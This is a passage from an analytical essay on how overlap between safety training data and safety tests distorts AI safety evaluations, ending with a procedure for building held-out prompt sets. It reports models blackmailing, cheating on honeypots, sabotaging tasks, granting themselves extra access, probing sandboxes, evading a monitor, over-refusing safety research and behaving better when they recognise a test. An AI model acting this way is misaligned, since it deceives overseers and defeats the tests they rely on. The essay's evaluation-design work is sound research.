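Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how similarly a model treats prompts in the same group, from 0 if the results are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts formed 130 groups of four. If ρ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to 208 independent prompts. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to 130, and the margin of error around a refusal rate of 90% would be about 5.2 percentage points, double the 2.6 for 520 independent prompts.

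Golchin and Wetter say that duplication can inflate safety scores. This happens if the repeated requests are easier to refuse than the rest, since each copy counts towards the average. If they are harder to refuse, duplication lowers the score. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets and inconsistent methods already make it hard to compare attacks and defences fairly. Duplicates leave a small dataset with even fewer distinct requests.

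Duplicates also undermine random splits. If a prompt has three near-duplicates and a developer randomly puts half of the benchmark into training, the chance that at least one of the three ends up in the training half is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Keeping near-duplicates on the same side of the split avoids this.

Using several benchmarks only partly solves the problem, because many of them are related. StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench all draw on AdvBench or HarmBench, directly or indirectly. Good results on all of them are therefore weaker evidence than good results on the same number of independent benchmarks.

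### Looking for duplicates in open training data

When a developer publishes the training data, researchers can look for exposure directly instead of inferring it from scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that would teach a model to solve a test item even though the wording is different. For example, one programming test asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain different code that does the same thing.

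The researchers converted about 260 gigabytes of text into numerical representations of its meaning and found the passages closest to each test item. They then used a judge model to identify duplicates. In the programming benchmarks MBPP and CodeForces, 100% and 76% of problems, respectively, had at least one duplicate. They found none for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. The reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. Olmo's developers have since fixed that error.

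These rates are sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly accepted just 1% of unrelated pairs, and the mistakes were independent, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false duplicate among 100 passages. To guard against this, the researchers had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. They consider their figures lower bounds, because the judge also missed real duplicates and they searched only a small part of the pretraining data.

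Ordinary filters would have caught very few of the duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a tool for approximate searches of very large text collections, lists 36 suspected cases of benchmark contamination that only its approximate search flagged. Manual checks confirmed several as semantic contamination.

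#### When exposure leaves no gap

The researchers also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MuSR puzzles, then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on each half, so the model improved just as much on the unseen puzzles as on those whose duplicates it had trained on. Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but it was close to chance both before and after training, so this result is weak evidence about whether the improvement carries over to other puzzles.

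Comparing published and new prompts can therefore miss contamination. Someone who wrote new puzzles in the style of MuSR would have found no gap and might have concluded that contamination had not affected the score, when it had added about 20 points. The comparison can also show a gap when there was no exposure, as it could have in Young's test.

A smaller proportion of duplicates also had an effect. The researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen puzzles than versions trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, the gap appeared only late in training, and part of it came from the comparison model getting worse.

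Results differed on the other benchmarks. Exact copies of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 17 points on those problems and only 2 points on the rest, while reworded duplicates raised it by 9 and 7 points respectively. Reworded duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised accuracy. So scores can't be corrected for contamination by a standard amount.

Keeping a test private would not have prevented most of this. Angulo and colleagues point out that withholding test items stops only direct exposure to those items, not training on their sources or on other items with the same structure. They recommend choosing in advance how to change the items without changing the skill they test, then reporting scores on both the original and changed items. A difference beyond chance would suggest, but not prove, that the model relies on a familiar pattern.

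All four benchmarks in the Olmo search test coding or reasoning. The closest equivalent for safety is Lu and colleagues' check for refusal-test prompts in their own training sources. A semantic search of a safety corpus would probably find more matches, but it would need a different definition of a duplicate. A model that learns a general rule from one harmful request could use it to refuse all the others, so the definition that works for programming problems might count the whole corpus as duplicates of the test. Counting only requests for the same harmful act would be more useful, although researchers would still have to decide how narrowly to define the act.

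## What developers report about their own training and tests

A developer can compare its training data directly with its safety tests, which outsiders can rarely do. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on generated honeypots. After this training, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model in situations far from the training data. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Haiku 4.5.

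### Narrow fit and recognition of the test

One explanation for Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate is narrow fit, meaning that the model learned how to act in situations like the honeypots and not much else. Such a model would also behave well if it found compromising emails at a real company, but it might falsify data in a real laboratory. The other explanation is evaluation awareness, meaning that the model behaves well because it recognises the test. That model might still blackmail a real executive. Anthropic reports evaluation awareness in the system cards for both models, which are the reports it publishes with each release. In work with the research organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI cites Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3 as models whose awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment results.

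Sonnet 4.5's worse behaviour in unfamiliar situations is consistent with narrow fit, but recognition could also explain it, because an unfamiliar scenario may be harder to recognise as a test. To separate the two explanations, a developer can keep the scenario the same and change only whether the model thinks it is a test. If recognition explains the good behaviour, the model should behave worse as its suspicion falls, whereas under narrow fit it should behave worse only when the scenario changes.

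Both can be true, and one may cause the other. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research warns that training on honeypots may make a model better at recognising them. The risk is greatest if the developer generates the training and test scenarios in the same way and real use looks different from both.

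#### Changing what the model believes

Anthropic tried to make a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, less likely to recognise tests by suppressing patterns in its internal activity that are associated with being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful system prompts. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This suggests that recognising the tests did not account for most of the model's good behaviour on them. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reveal a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real.

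An outside evaluator tried the opposite, telling a model that it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to the start of a honeypot prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The table shows how often two Claude models then cheated:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
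| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less often than the older one, by 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. A developer whose test was as obvious as the labelled version would therefore have measured twice the improvement. Even the 23 points could be too high, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test without being told.

peralice describes the work as very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. Another result points the same way, however. Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 across a set of honeypots. On an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated too, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

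#### When recognition makes the score worse

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings. They compared the results with how the models behaved in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points.

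Statements that the model was being evaluated appeared in its reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real ones. How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they interpreted it as a test of resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as an attack. The test cases and real ones were only approximately matched, and the researchers caution that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

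Voicing suspicion may also make little difference to how a model behaves. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated project in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it didn't.

A developer therefore needs to measure the effect of test recognition as well as its frequency. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, reports the frequency. Investigators with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of the test was connected to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36%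 for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

cheema's objection is that the card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic itself says that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports.

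### How Anthropic says it keeps its tests separate

In the section on contamination and Goodharting in its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it uses canary strings to exclude public test datasets from training, and that it did not build copies or near-copies of its alignment tests to train on. It also says it doesn't train directly against its audits or the systems that monitor the model in training and deployment.

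Test scenarios could still reach the training data despite these statements. A web page that discusses a public test may describe its scenarios without including the canary string. The promise about near-copies covers only data that Anthropic built itself, and the section doesn't define how similar two scenarios must be to count as near-copies. It is unclear, for example, whether a scenario with the same temptation in a different company would qualify.

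Anthropic acts on what its audits and monitoring find, but it develops each fix using the separate validation test and training data described earlier.

In one example from the report, a Claude model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Researchers traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets on the safety of AI agents, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They confirmed that those features changed the refusal rate, then corrected the imbalance. They did this without training on any AI safety research requests, so if the model now accepts such requests, it can't be because it memorised examples of them.

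Finding the cause of a problem is slow. Anthropic spent several months on its fix for blackmail, and it hasn't tried to fix some other problems, including models reporting suspected wrongdoing on their own initiative, because it hasn't studied their causes closely enough.

#### A fix based on real use

The most worrying behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared when Anthropic's staff used the model for their own work, not in its tests. The model sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added reinforcement-learning environments that penalised this behaviour. Some of these environments started after the misbehaviour had happened, and the model had to admit it and avoid making things worse.

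Developers built these environments without checking them against any evaluation and deliberately made them different from the evaluations and the internal tasks that had revealed the problem. They rewarded the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, since a reward for finishing the task could have encouraged it to break the rules more discreetly. Anthropic concludes that any later improvement on similar internal tasks must come from generalisation.

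That conclusion is reasonable if the environments were as different as Anthropic says. Internal use also has an advantage over a fixed test, because employees keep bringing new tasks and a model has no test to recognise. But ordinary work rarely includes extreme or adversarial situations, and Anthropic relies on its audits for those.

### Reasoning text that reached the reward code

Training can make a test less reliable even when the test prompts are kept out of it, because it can affect the evidence that testers use. Testers often read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test or is planning to deceive someone. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave those signs out, which makes its reasoning less useful as evidence.

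Anthropic tries to avoid this, but a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate, known exception, filters with access to earlier models' reasoning selected some of the fine-tuning data.

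Anthropic isn't sure how much the error changed the model, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about zero in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also a much more capable model, so this increase can't be attributed to the error.

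#### Redwood's criticism

Redwood's post argues that the error shows a weakness in how Anthropic develops its models. It was at least the second such error. A separate fault had exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training, and Anthropic should have changed its process after finding it. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

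The post suggests that someone could have found the larger error by reading the exact input to the reward code for 100 random episodes. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random 100 include at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

Reading a sample of episodes has only about a 1% chance of revealing a fault that affects 0.01% of them. Redwood therefore also proposes an automated check that changes only the reasoning in an episode and tests whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks. These are guesses by people outside the company. Sampling works only if the person reading the episodes knows that the reward code shouldn't see the reasoning.

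Redwood notes that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning. It credits Anthropic for disclosing the incidents and doesn't consider them typical of the company's safety work. One contributor thinks that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but that these errors are not the main reason.

Anthropic had already conceded part of the argument in the risk report. It judged that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed no significant safety risk for Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Redwood and Anthropic disagree mainly about urgency. Redwood wants the processes fixed while mistakes are still mostly embarrassing, because later decisions about dangerous models will depend on the same kinds of measurement.

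### What the newest reports disclose

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes one argument from how the company trained its models and another from how they performed in alignment tests. If one argument proves weak, the other may still hold. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 relies on that report to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

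The Mythos 5.2 card, published in November, updates the earlier argument instead of making a new one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in its summary of training. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the model's greater capabilities weaken the argument from alignment tests, but says other evidence is enough to support its conclusion. Mowshowitz largely accepts this for now but worries that the company could explain away one more small change with each update until the original argument no longer holds.

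#### Training against rule-breaking in sandboxes

Anthropic's results on Siren, a newer honeypot test, again raise the question of how closely training resembled the test. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that Anthropic has deliberately weakened, and leaves something useful just outside it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved 25.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.6–1.6% for the newest models.

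The newest models had received extra training against breaking rules during autonomous work, through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Oscar O'Rahilly, who co-led the work on Siren, said this could be a main reason for the improvement. The low rates are evidence of generalisation only if that training looked unlike Siren. Kutasov and colleagues' statement about honeypots doesn't settle this, because they made it in May 2026, before Anthropic released these models.

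A model can also look much safer, without any change in its training, if the test counts only misuse or gives clear instructions. Recent Claude models looked or went outside the sandbox 21–32% of the time, but seldom misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

#### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. According to Infobae's summary, fixed tests help developers compare models and notice when one gets worse, but a model may work out how the tests are graded. A scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

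In a July 2026 account of models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes building tests from failures it had observed in internal use. It reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in deployment. This is better evidence than improved test results alone, because deployment brings new cases. But the company also rebuilt its monitoring and safeguards after the failures, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

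Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Google's automated tests and manual red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards. Google's documentation for its Gemini models reports separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities. These tests are not necessarily held out, since a developer can train on the prompts its red team wrote.

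The table compares these disclosures. The last column lists what is needed to determine whether safety training overlapped with the tests, or how much recognition affected the results.

| Developer and source | What it discloses | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 risk report | Excludes public test sets with canary strings; built no near-copies of alignment tests for training; does not train directly against audits | The training data and alignment tests, to compare them |
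| Anthropic, August 2026 risk report | Argues separately from training and alignment tests; warns that evaluation awareness may be underestimated | The data and transcripts behind each argument |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card, as reported by cheema | Links test awareness to a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | Results with awareness suppressed or the tests made more realistic |
| Anthropic's Siren test, as reported by ETV Bharat | Gave newer models extra training against rule-breaking | The extra training data, to compare with Siren |
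| OpenAI, July 2026 | Built tests from real failures; saw safer deployment after improving on them | The training data for the fixes, and deployment rates before and after |
| OpenAI, December 2026 | Uses fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits | A record of which tests influenced training, and how |
| Google, as reported by Business Standard | Uses automated tests and red-teaming | The source of the test prompts and whether any entered training |

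Anthropic's April report is the most specific about held-out alignment tests, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's tests overlap less with training than OpenAI's or Google's. When a company describes its tests only in general terms, readers can't tell whether it kept them entirely separate from training or trained on all of them.

### What outsiders can check

Self-reports are most convincing when they make the developer look worse. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing the error in its reward code or saying that it had trained two models on honeypots. A statement that no overlap exists is harder to rely on, even from an honest developer, because the developer may not know. Anthropic, for example, trained several models without noticing the reward-code error.

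Developers can also misdescribe their own training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first said that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this, saying it had reshuffled the public training and test sets together and trained on part of the combination. Readers could not have found the mistake from the original card. It didn't invalidate the reported scores, because they came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

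Readers can still compare reports and notice claims that lack evidence. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did this in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares Anthropic's reporting with that of OpenAI and Google. Outside readers like these can assess how transparent and verifiable the reports are, but they can't search the training data. Anthropic also redacted parts of the public Mythos Preview report, including material in the contamination section, to protect its intellectual property. It made the redacted text available to its staff and planned to show it to some external reviewers.

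Outsiders can avoid relying on the developer's account by writing new tests. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security. If their prompts were new and unlike the training data, a good result would be evidence of generalisation. But testers who can't see the training data can't be sure how much their prompts differ from it, and the model may still recognise the prompts as tests.

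To establish overlap directly, an assessor needs access to both the training data and the tests. The assessor could then search for near-duplicates, check whether the same generator produced both, and read a sample of the inputs to the reward code. To detect repeated adjustment, the assessor would also need the developer's records of its test runs.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors for a first phase of embedded reviews. One of them, the research organisation Transluce, describes its part in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well the company's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting faults in how a task is scored). Transluce plans to share its findings with OpenAI and the public.

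Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That access matters for detecting contamination because an assessor who sees only the tests can judge whether they are realistic and well graded, but has to rely on the developer's account of what the model trained on.

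## How to derive a held-out prompt set from a safety corpus

Preventing overlap between training and tests is much easier than looking for it afterwards. A developer can set aside part of a safety corpus before training, work out what each withheld item was supposed to teach, and write new prompts that test the same lesson in different circumstances.

Developers have to hold out part of the corpus before training. Once a model has trained on the whole corpus, prompts derived from any part of it may not show how that model handles new cases, and the developer needs prompts from unrelated sources instead.

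The table follows an invented corpus of 10,000 items through the procedure. All the counts for this corpus, here and below, are illustrative.

| Step | What the developer has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Record where each item came from | 10,000 items |
| Group related items | 4,220 groups |
| Withhold a tenth of the groups | 422 groups, containing 1,000 items |
| State the risk and principle in each group | 400 usable groups |
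| Write three new scenarios for each | 1,200 prompts |
| Remove near-duplicates | 1,000 prompts |
| Agree on the right behaviour | 900 prompts |
| Add harmless counterparts | 800 pairs |
| Pilot on unexposed models | 540 pairs |
| Match with independent prompts for difficulty | 450 pairs |
| Freeze and restrict access | 350 hidden pairs and 100 practice pairs |

### Grouping and splitting

For every item, the developer records who or what wrote it, the template or document it came from, the date, and any judge model that filtered it. It is best to do this while building the corpus, because much of it is hard to recover later.

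The developer then groups items that share a template, a source document or an underlying request. In the invented corpus, contractors wrote 3,000 unrelated requests, plus another 1,000 requests in three wordings each. A language model wrote ten versions of each of 200 logged conversations and filled in 20 templates with 100 different objects each. Counting each unrelated request as its own group, the corpus has 4,220 groups.

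Groups in a real corpus can overlap. A template may produce a request that a contractor also wrote, in which case the developer should merge the two groups. But if the developer merges every pair of groups with anything in common, half the corpus can end up in one group. A shared template or request is usually a good reason to merge, while a shared author often isn't. To check whether a model depends on one contractor's style, the developer can hold out everything that contractor wrote as a separate test.

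A random split ignores the groups. This is what happens on average if the developer withholds 1,000 items at random:

| Items in the group | Groups | Items | Withheld at random | Withheld, with a relative in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 297 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 4,220 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 697 |

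About 70% of the test items have a related item in the training set. When a request has three wordings and one is in the test set, the chance that the other two are also there is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

If the developer instead withholds a tenth of the groups of each size, the test set still has 1,000 items, but none is related to a training item unless the grouping missed the connection. However, the test set then includes only two of the 20 templates, so the results for templated requests depend heavily on which two.

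Removing exact repeats from a random split gives weaker protection. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) split 10,931 preference pairs into training, validation and test data, then dropped training pairs whose prompt also appeared in the validation or test data. This removed 263 to 282 pairs, depending on the model. Matching exact text would not remove a training prompt that makes the same request as a validation or test prompt in different words.

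### Writing new scenarios

For each withheld group, the developer writes a card that states the risk, the principle behind the right answer, and any facts that would change the answer. For the lock-picking requests in the earlier example, the risk is burglary. The principle is that the model shouldn't help someone enter a place they have no right to enter. The answer changes if the person is locked out of their own home. In the invented corpus, 22 groups have no clear principle, perhaps because their sample answers contradict each other, and dropping them leaves 400 groups.

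The people or models that write the new scenarios should see the cards but not the original items, so they can't copy the wording. If a language model writes the scenarios, it should come from a different family than the model that generated the corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* used one model to write both its matched and withheld questions, which made the two sets more alike than their sources were.

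Chen and colleagues required each benchmark they hid from their automated researchers to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents optimised, but to come from a different distribution. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, as different mechanisms. Training against the first may have no effect on the second, and that failure would be little evidence of whether the training generalises to new cases of lying under pressure.

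They describe three kinds of holdout, which a developer can also use when writing from a card:

| Kind | Example from Chen and colleagues | Example for the lock-picking card |
|---|---|---|
| New scenario | Text-adventure games that the agents had not optimised for | Someone wants to open an ex-partner's storage unit |
| New domain | A different dataset, which tests for errors in summaries | Someone wants to read a colleague's email |
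| New format | A model that uses tools and meets hidden instructions | A message asks an AI agent that runs a building to unlock a flat |

One prompt of each kind for each of the 400 cards makes 1,200 prompts. The developer should report results for the three kinds separately, because a model may do well on new scenarios but poorly on new formats.

Developers can use the same-mechanism criterion to excuse a failure after testing. In the last example, the model has to act instead of giving advice, so a developer whose model unlocks the flat could say that this was a different mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4's developers could have said the same about its honeypot results, since its safety training was mostly chat, but they would still have needed to know about the blackmail. It is therefore better to write on the card, before testing, which situations the training is supposed to cover.

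Results on a test split from the training distribution can also hide large differences. Kumar and colleagues compared five ways of ordering safety data during training. On held-out pairs from the same data, models trained in the five ways preferred the safe answer at rates within about three points of each other. But on three benchmarks from other sources, models trained with their own method gave harmful answers 13.6 points less often than those trained with the standard one. The two tests measure different things, so the change of source may not explain the whole gap.

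#### Withholding a whole subject

A stricter approach excludes test items on any subject that appears in training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark for emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. If a model trained to write insecure code also wrote malware on request, that would not count as emergent misalignment because it is too close to the training.

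Domingues and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort 3,202 test items into 14 subjects, such as health, finance and sport, and an "other" category, then reviewed every label by hand. If a model's training data contained even one example on a subject, they excluded all test items on that subject for that model. For instance, a dataset of "evil" answers has only three examples about cars among its 4,681, so they removed every test item about cars for models trained on it.

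This can remove most of a test set. After training on incorrect science answers, only 49 of 400 items about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons remained. The researchers require at least 100 items for each behaviour, so they dropped this one for that dataset.

The rule also never excludes items labelled "other". For the "evil" dataset, it kept 52.1% of test items, and the published counts imply that about 97% of those were labelled "other". 1,475 of the training examples had the same label, so for most of the kept test items, the rule doesn't guarantee a subject different from those in the training data.

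A broad safety corpus touches nearly every subject, so applying this rule after training would leave very little to test. The developer would have to withhold a subject, such as financial crime, when splitting the corpus. A released model should probably learn from those examples too, so it may make sense to train an experimental copy without them. The copy's results would be only indirect evidence about the released model.

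### Removing near-duplicates

The new prompts may still resemble the training data, so the developer compares them with the 9,000 training items and any other safety data the model will see. Looking for shared runs of words takes the least compute. Developers use very different rules for this, and *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on filtering pretraining data, says that a generally applicable rule is hard to specify.

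*Tulu 3* compares only the prompts, because developers often regenerate the answers. It counts a test prompt as overlapping with a training example if more than half of the prompt's tokens fall within eight-token runs that the two share. A dataset counts as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the prompts in any evaluation, so it could overlap with ten prompts in a 500-prompt test and still pass. The developers removed every dataset contaminated with the evaluations they had reserved for final testing.

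The length of the run makes a big difference. Take these three requests:

- "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?"
- "How do I open my neighbour's car without a key?"
- "I have no key to the flat next door. What's a way in?"

The first two requests share a run of six words and another of three. A search for eight-word runs would miss this overlap, but a search for three-word runs would match nine of the ten words in the second request. The third request shares no two consecutive words with the first, so no search for shared runs would connect them.

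*Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, flags any training task that shares a run of 13 tokens with a test task. That threshold is reasonable for long, detailed task descriptions, but a 12-token harmful request could never be flagged, even if the training data contained an exact copy.

Very short runs remove too much data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a guard model, first matched runs of four characters, which removed 92–96% of the candidate training data. It then switched to runs of three words.

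*Olmo 3* describes decon, a search tool meant to find training text that derives directly from a test item. Decon's documentation distinguishes such text from text that was only a source for the item. This distinction makes sense for a history quiz, since a model should be allowed to train on text about history. It is less suitable here, because the split is meant to keep material from the same source on one side.

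Other researchers were still using tools like these in 2026. *Optimsyn* (2026), a method for generating training data, uses the Tulu toolkit to search for five-token runs and then for text with a similar meaning. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining dataset, ran a pipeline also called decon on about 62 million documents. The pipeline found 243 documents that overlapped with benchmarks, matching 517 test items.

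#### Similar meanings

The second search uses embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The corpus can help the developer set a threshold for how similar two embeddings must be before someone looks at the pair. The invented corpus contains 1,000 requests in three wordings each, so the developer can choose a threshold that catches, say, 95% of those known rewordings.

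Embeddings capture topic better than intention. "How do I get into my neighbour's flat?" and "How do I get into my own flat?" may have very similar embeddings, although the right answers differ. A judge model should check whether each flagged pair asks for the same act, and a person should review the doubtful ones. In the invented example, word overlap removes 40 of the 1,200 prompts. The embedding search flags another 300, and reviewers confirm that 160 of them are near-duplicates. Removing those leaves 1,000 prompts.

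The developer should repeat the search on the final training data, because datasets change between planning and training. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a second search, run after training, which found that 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public safety dataset, overlapped with the training data, including 176 exact matches. The developers had already used Aegis-2.0, among other sets, to filter the training data, so the filtering had missed many overlapping prompts. They left their own reserved test set out of the second search, so its remaining overlap is unknown.

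### Deciding what the right answer is

The labels in a safety corpus may not show what behaviour a test should expect. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check two popular preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it judged 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe, because the label marks only the safer of two answers. In HH-RLHF, it judged 87.2% of the rejected answers safe, because many were rejected for being less helpful. Only 11.8% of the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

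Refusing is also not always the right behaviour. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the model to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be one of the most dangerous things to do. Each task comes with a list of possible risks that is shown to the judge but not to the tested model. The cards could serve the same purpose.

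For each prompt, the developer should also decide how to count refusals. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as safe when a prompt asks for something dangerous. When they test for sycophancy or deception, they exclude refusals because there is no answer to compare with the truth. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, misbehaves on 10 and answers 40 well. Its rate of misbehaviour is 10% if refusals count as safe and 20% if they are excluded.

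In the invented example, two reviewers label each prompt independently and discuss their disagreements. They still disagree on 100 of the 1,000 prompts, so the developer drops those.

#### Harmless counterparts

Each of the remaining 900 prompts needs a counterpart that looks similar but is harmless, so the model should answer it. For the storage-unit prompt, the user could be the tenant, who has a rental agreement but lost the key. The counterparts go through the same searches and reviews. If 100 of them fail, 800 pairs remain.

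A model should get credit for a pair only if it refuses the harmful prompt and helps with the harmless one. A model that refuses everything then scores zero. If a model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and helps with 90% of the harmless ones, it handles between 85% and 90% of the pairs correctly, depending on how many of its mistakes fall in the same pairs.

Both halves are needed because, across all the training methods Plaut tried, models that scored higher for safety tended to score lower for helpfulness. He also found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness instructions were mostly about whether the model had completed the task safely. He removed the references to safety so that the helpfulness score would not partly measure safety again.

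### Piloting on unexposed models

A pilot on unexposed models helps find prompts that are faulty, too easy or too hard. Suppose the developer collects five answers to each of the 800 harmful prompts from each of four unexposed models, and all 20 answers are safe for 240 of the prompts. Those 240 prompts can't distinguish between the models, and training on the safety corpus can't improve the score on them.

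None of the four models answers another 60 prompts safely, so these prompts don't distinguish between them either. But the exposed model may do better on them, so reviewers shouldn't discard them automatically. They should check whether the label is wrong or the task requires a skill the models lack. If they reject 20 prompts on those grounds, 540 pairs remain.

Chen and colleagues apply similar limits to whole benchmarks. They use a benchmark only if the untrained model scores between 0.05 and 0.9, because a score near zero may reflect a lack of ability. They also require at least 25 test cases, counting all items made from one scenario as a single case. That minimum is low, since with 25 cases and a score of 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points.

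Discarding easy prompts lowers the scores. If the four models gave safe answers 70% of the time on all 800 harmful prompts, they would do so only 59% of the time on the remaining 540. The remaining prompts are useful for comparing models, but the score no longer estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts like the original 800. The discarded prompts can still serve as regression tests.

#### Matching for difficulty

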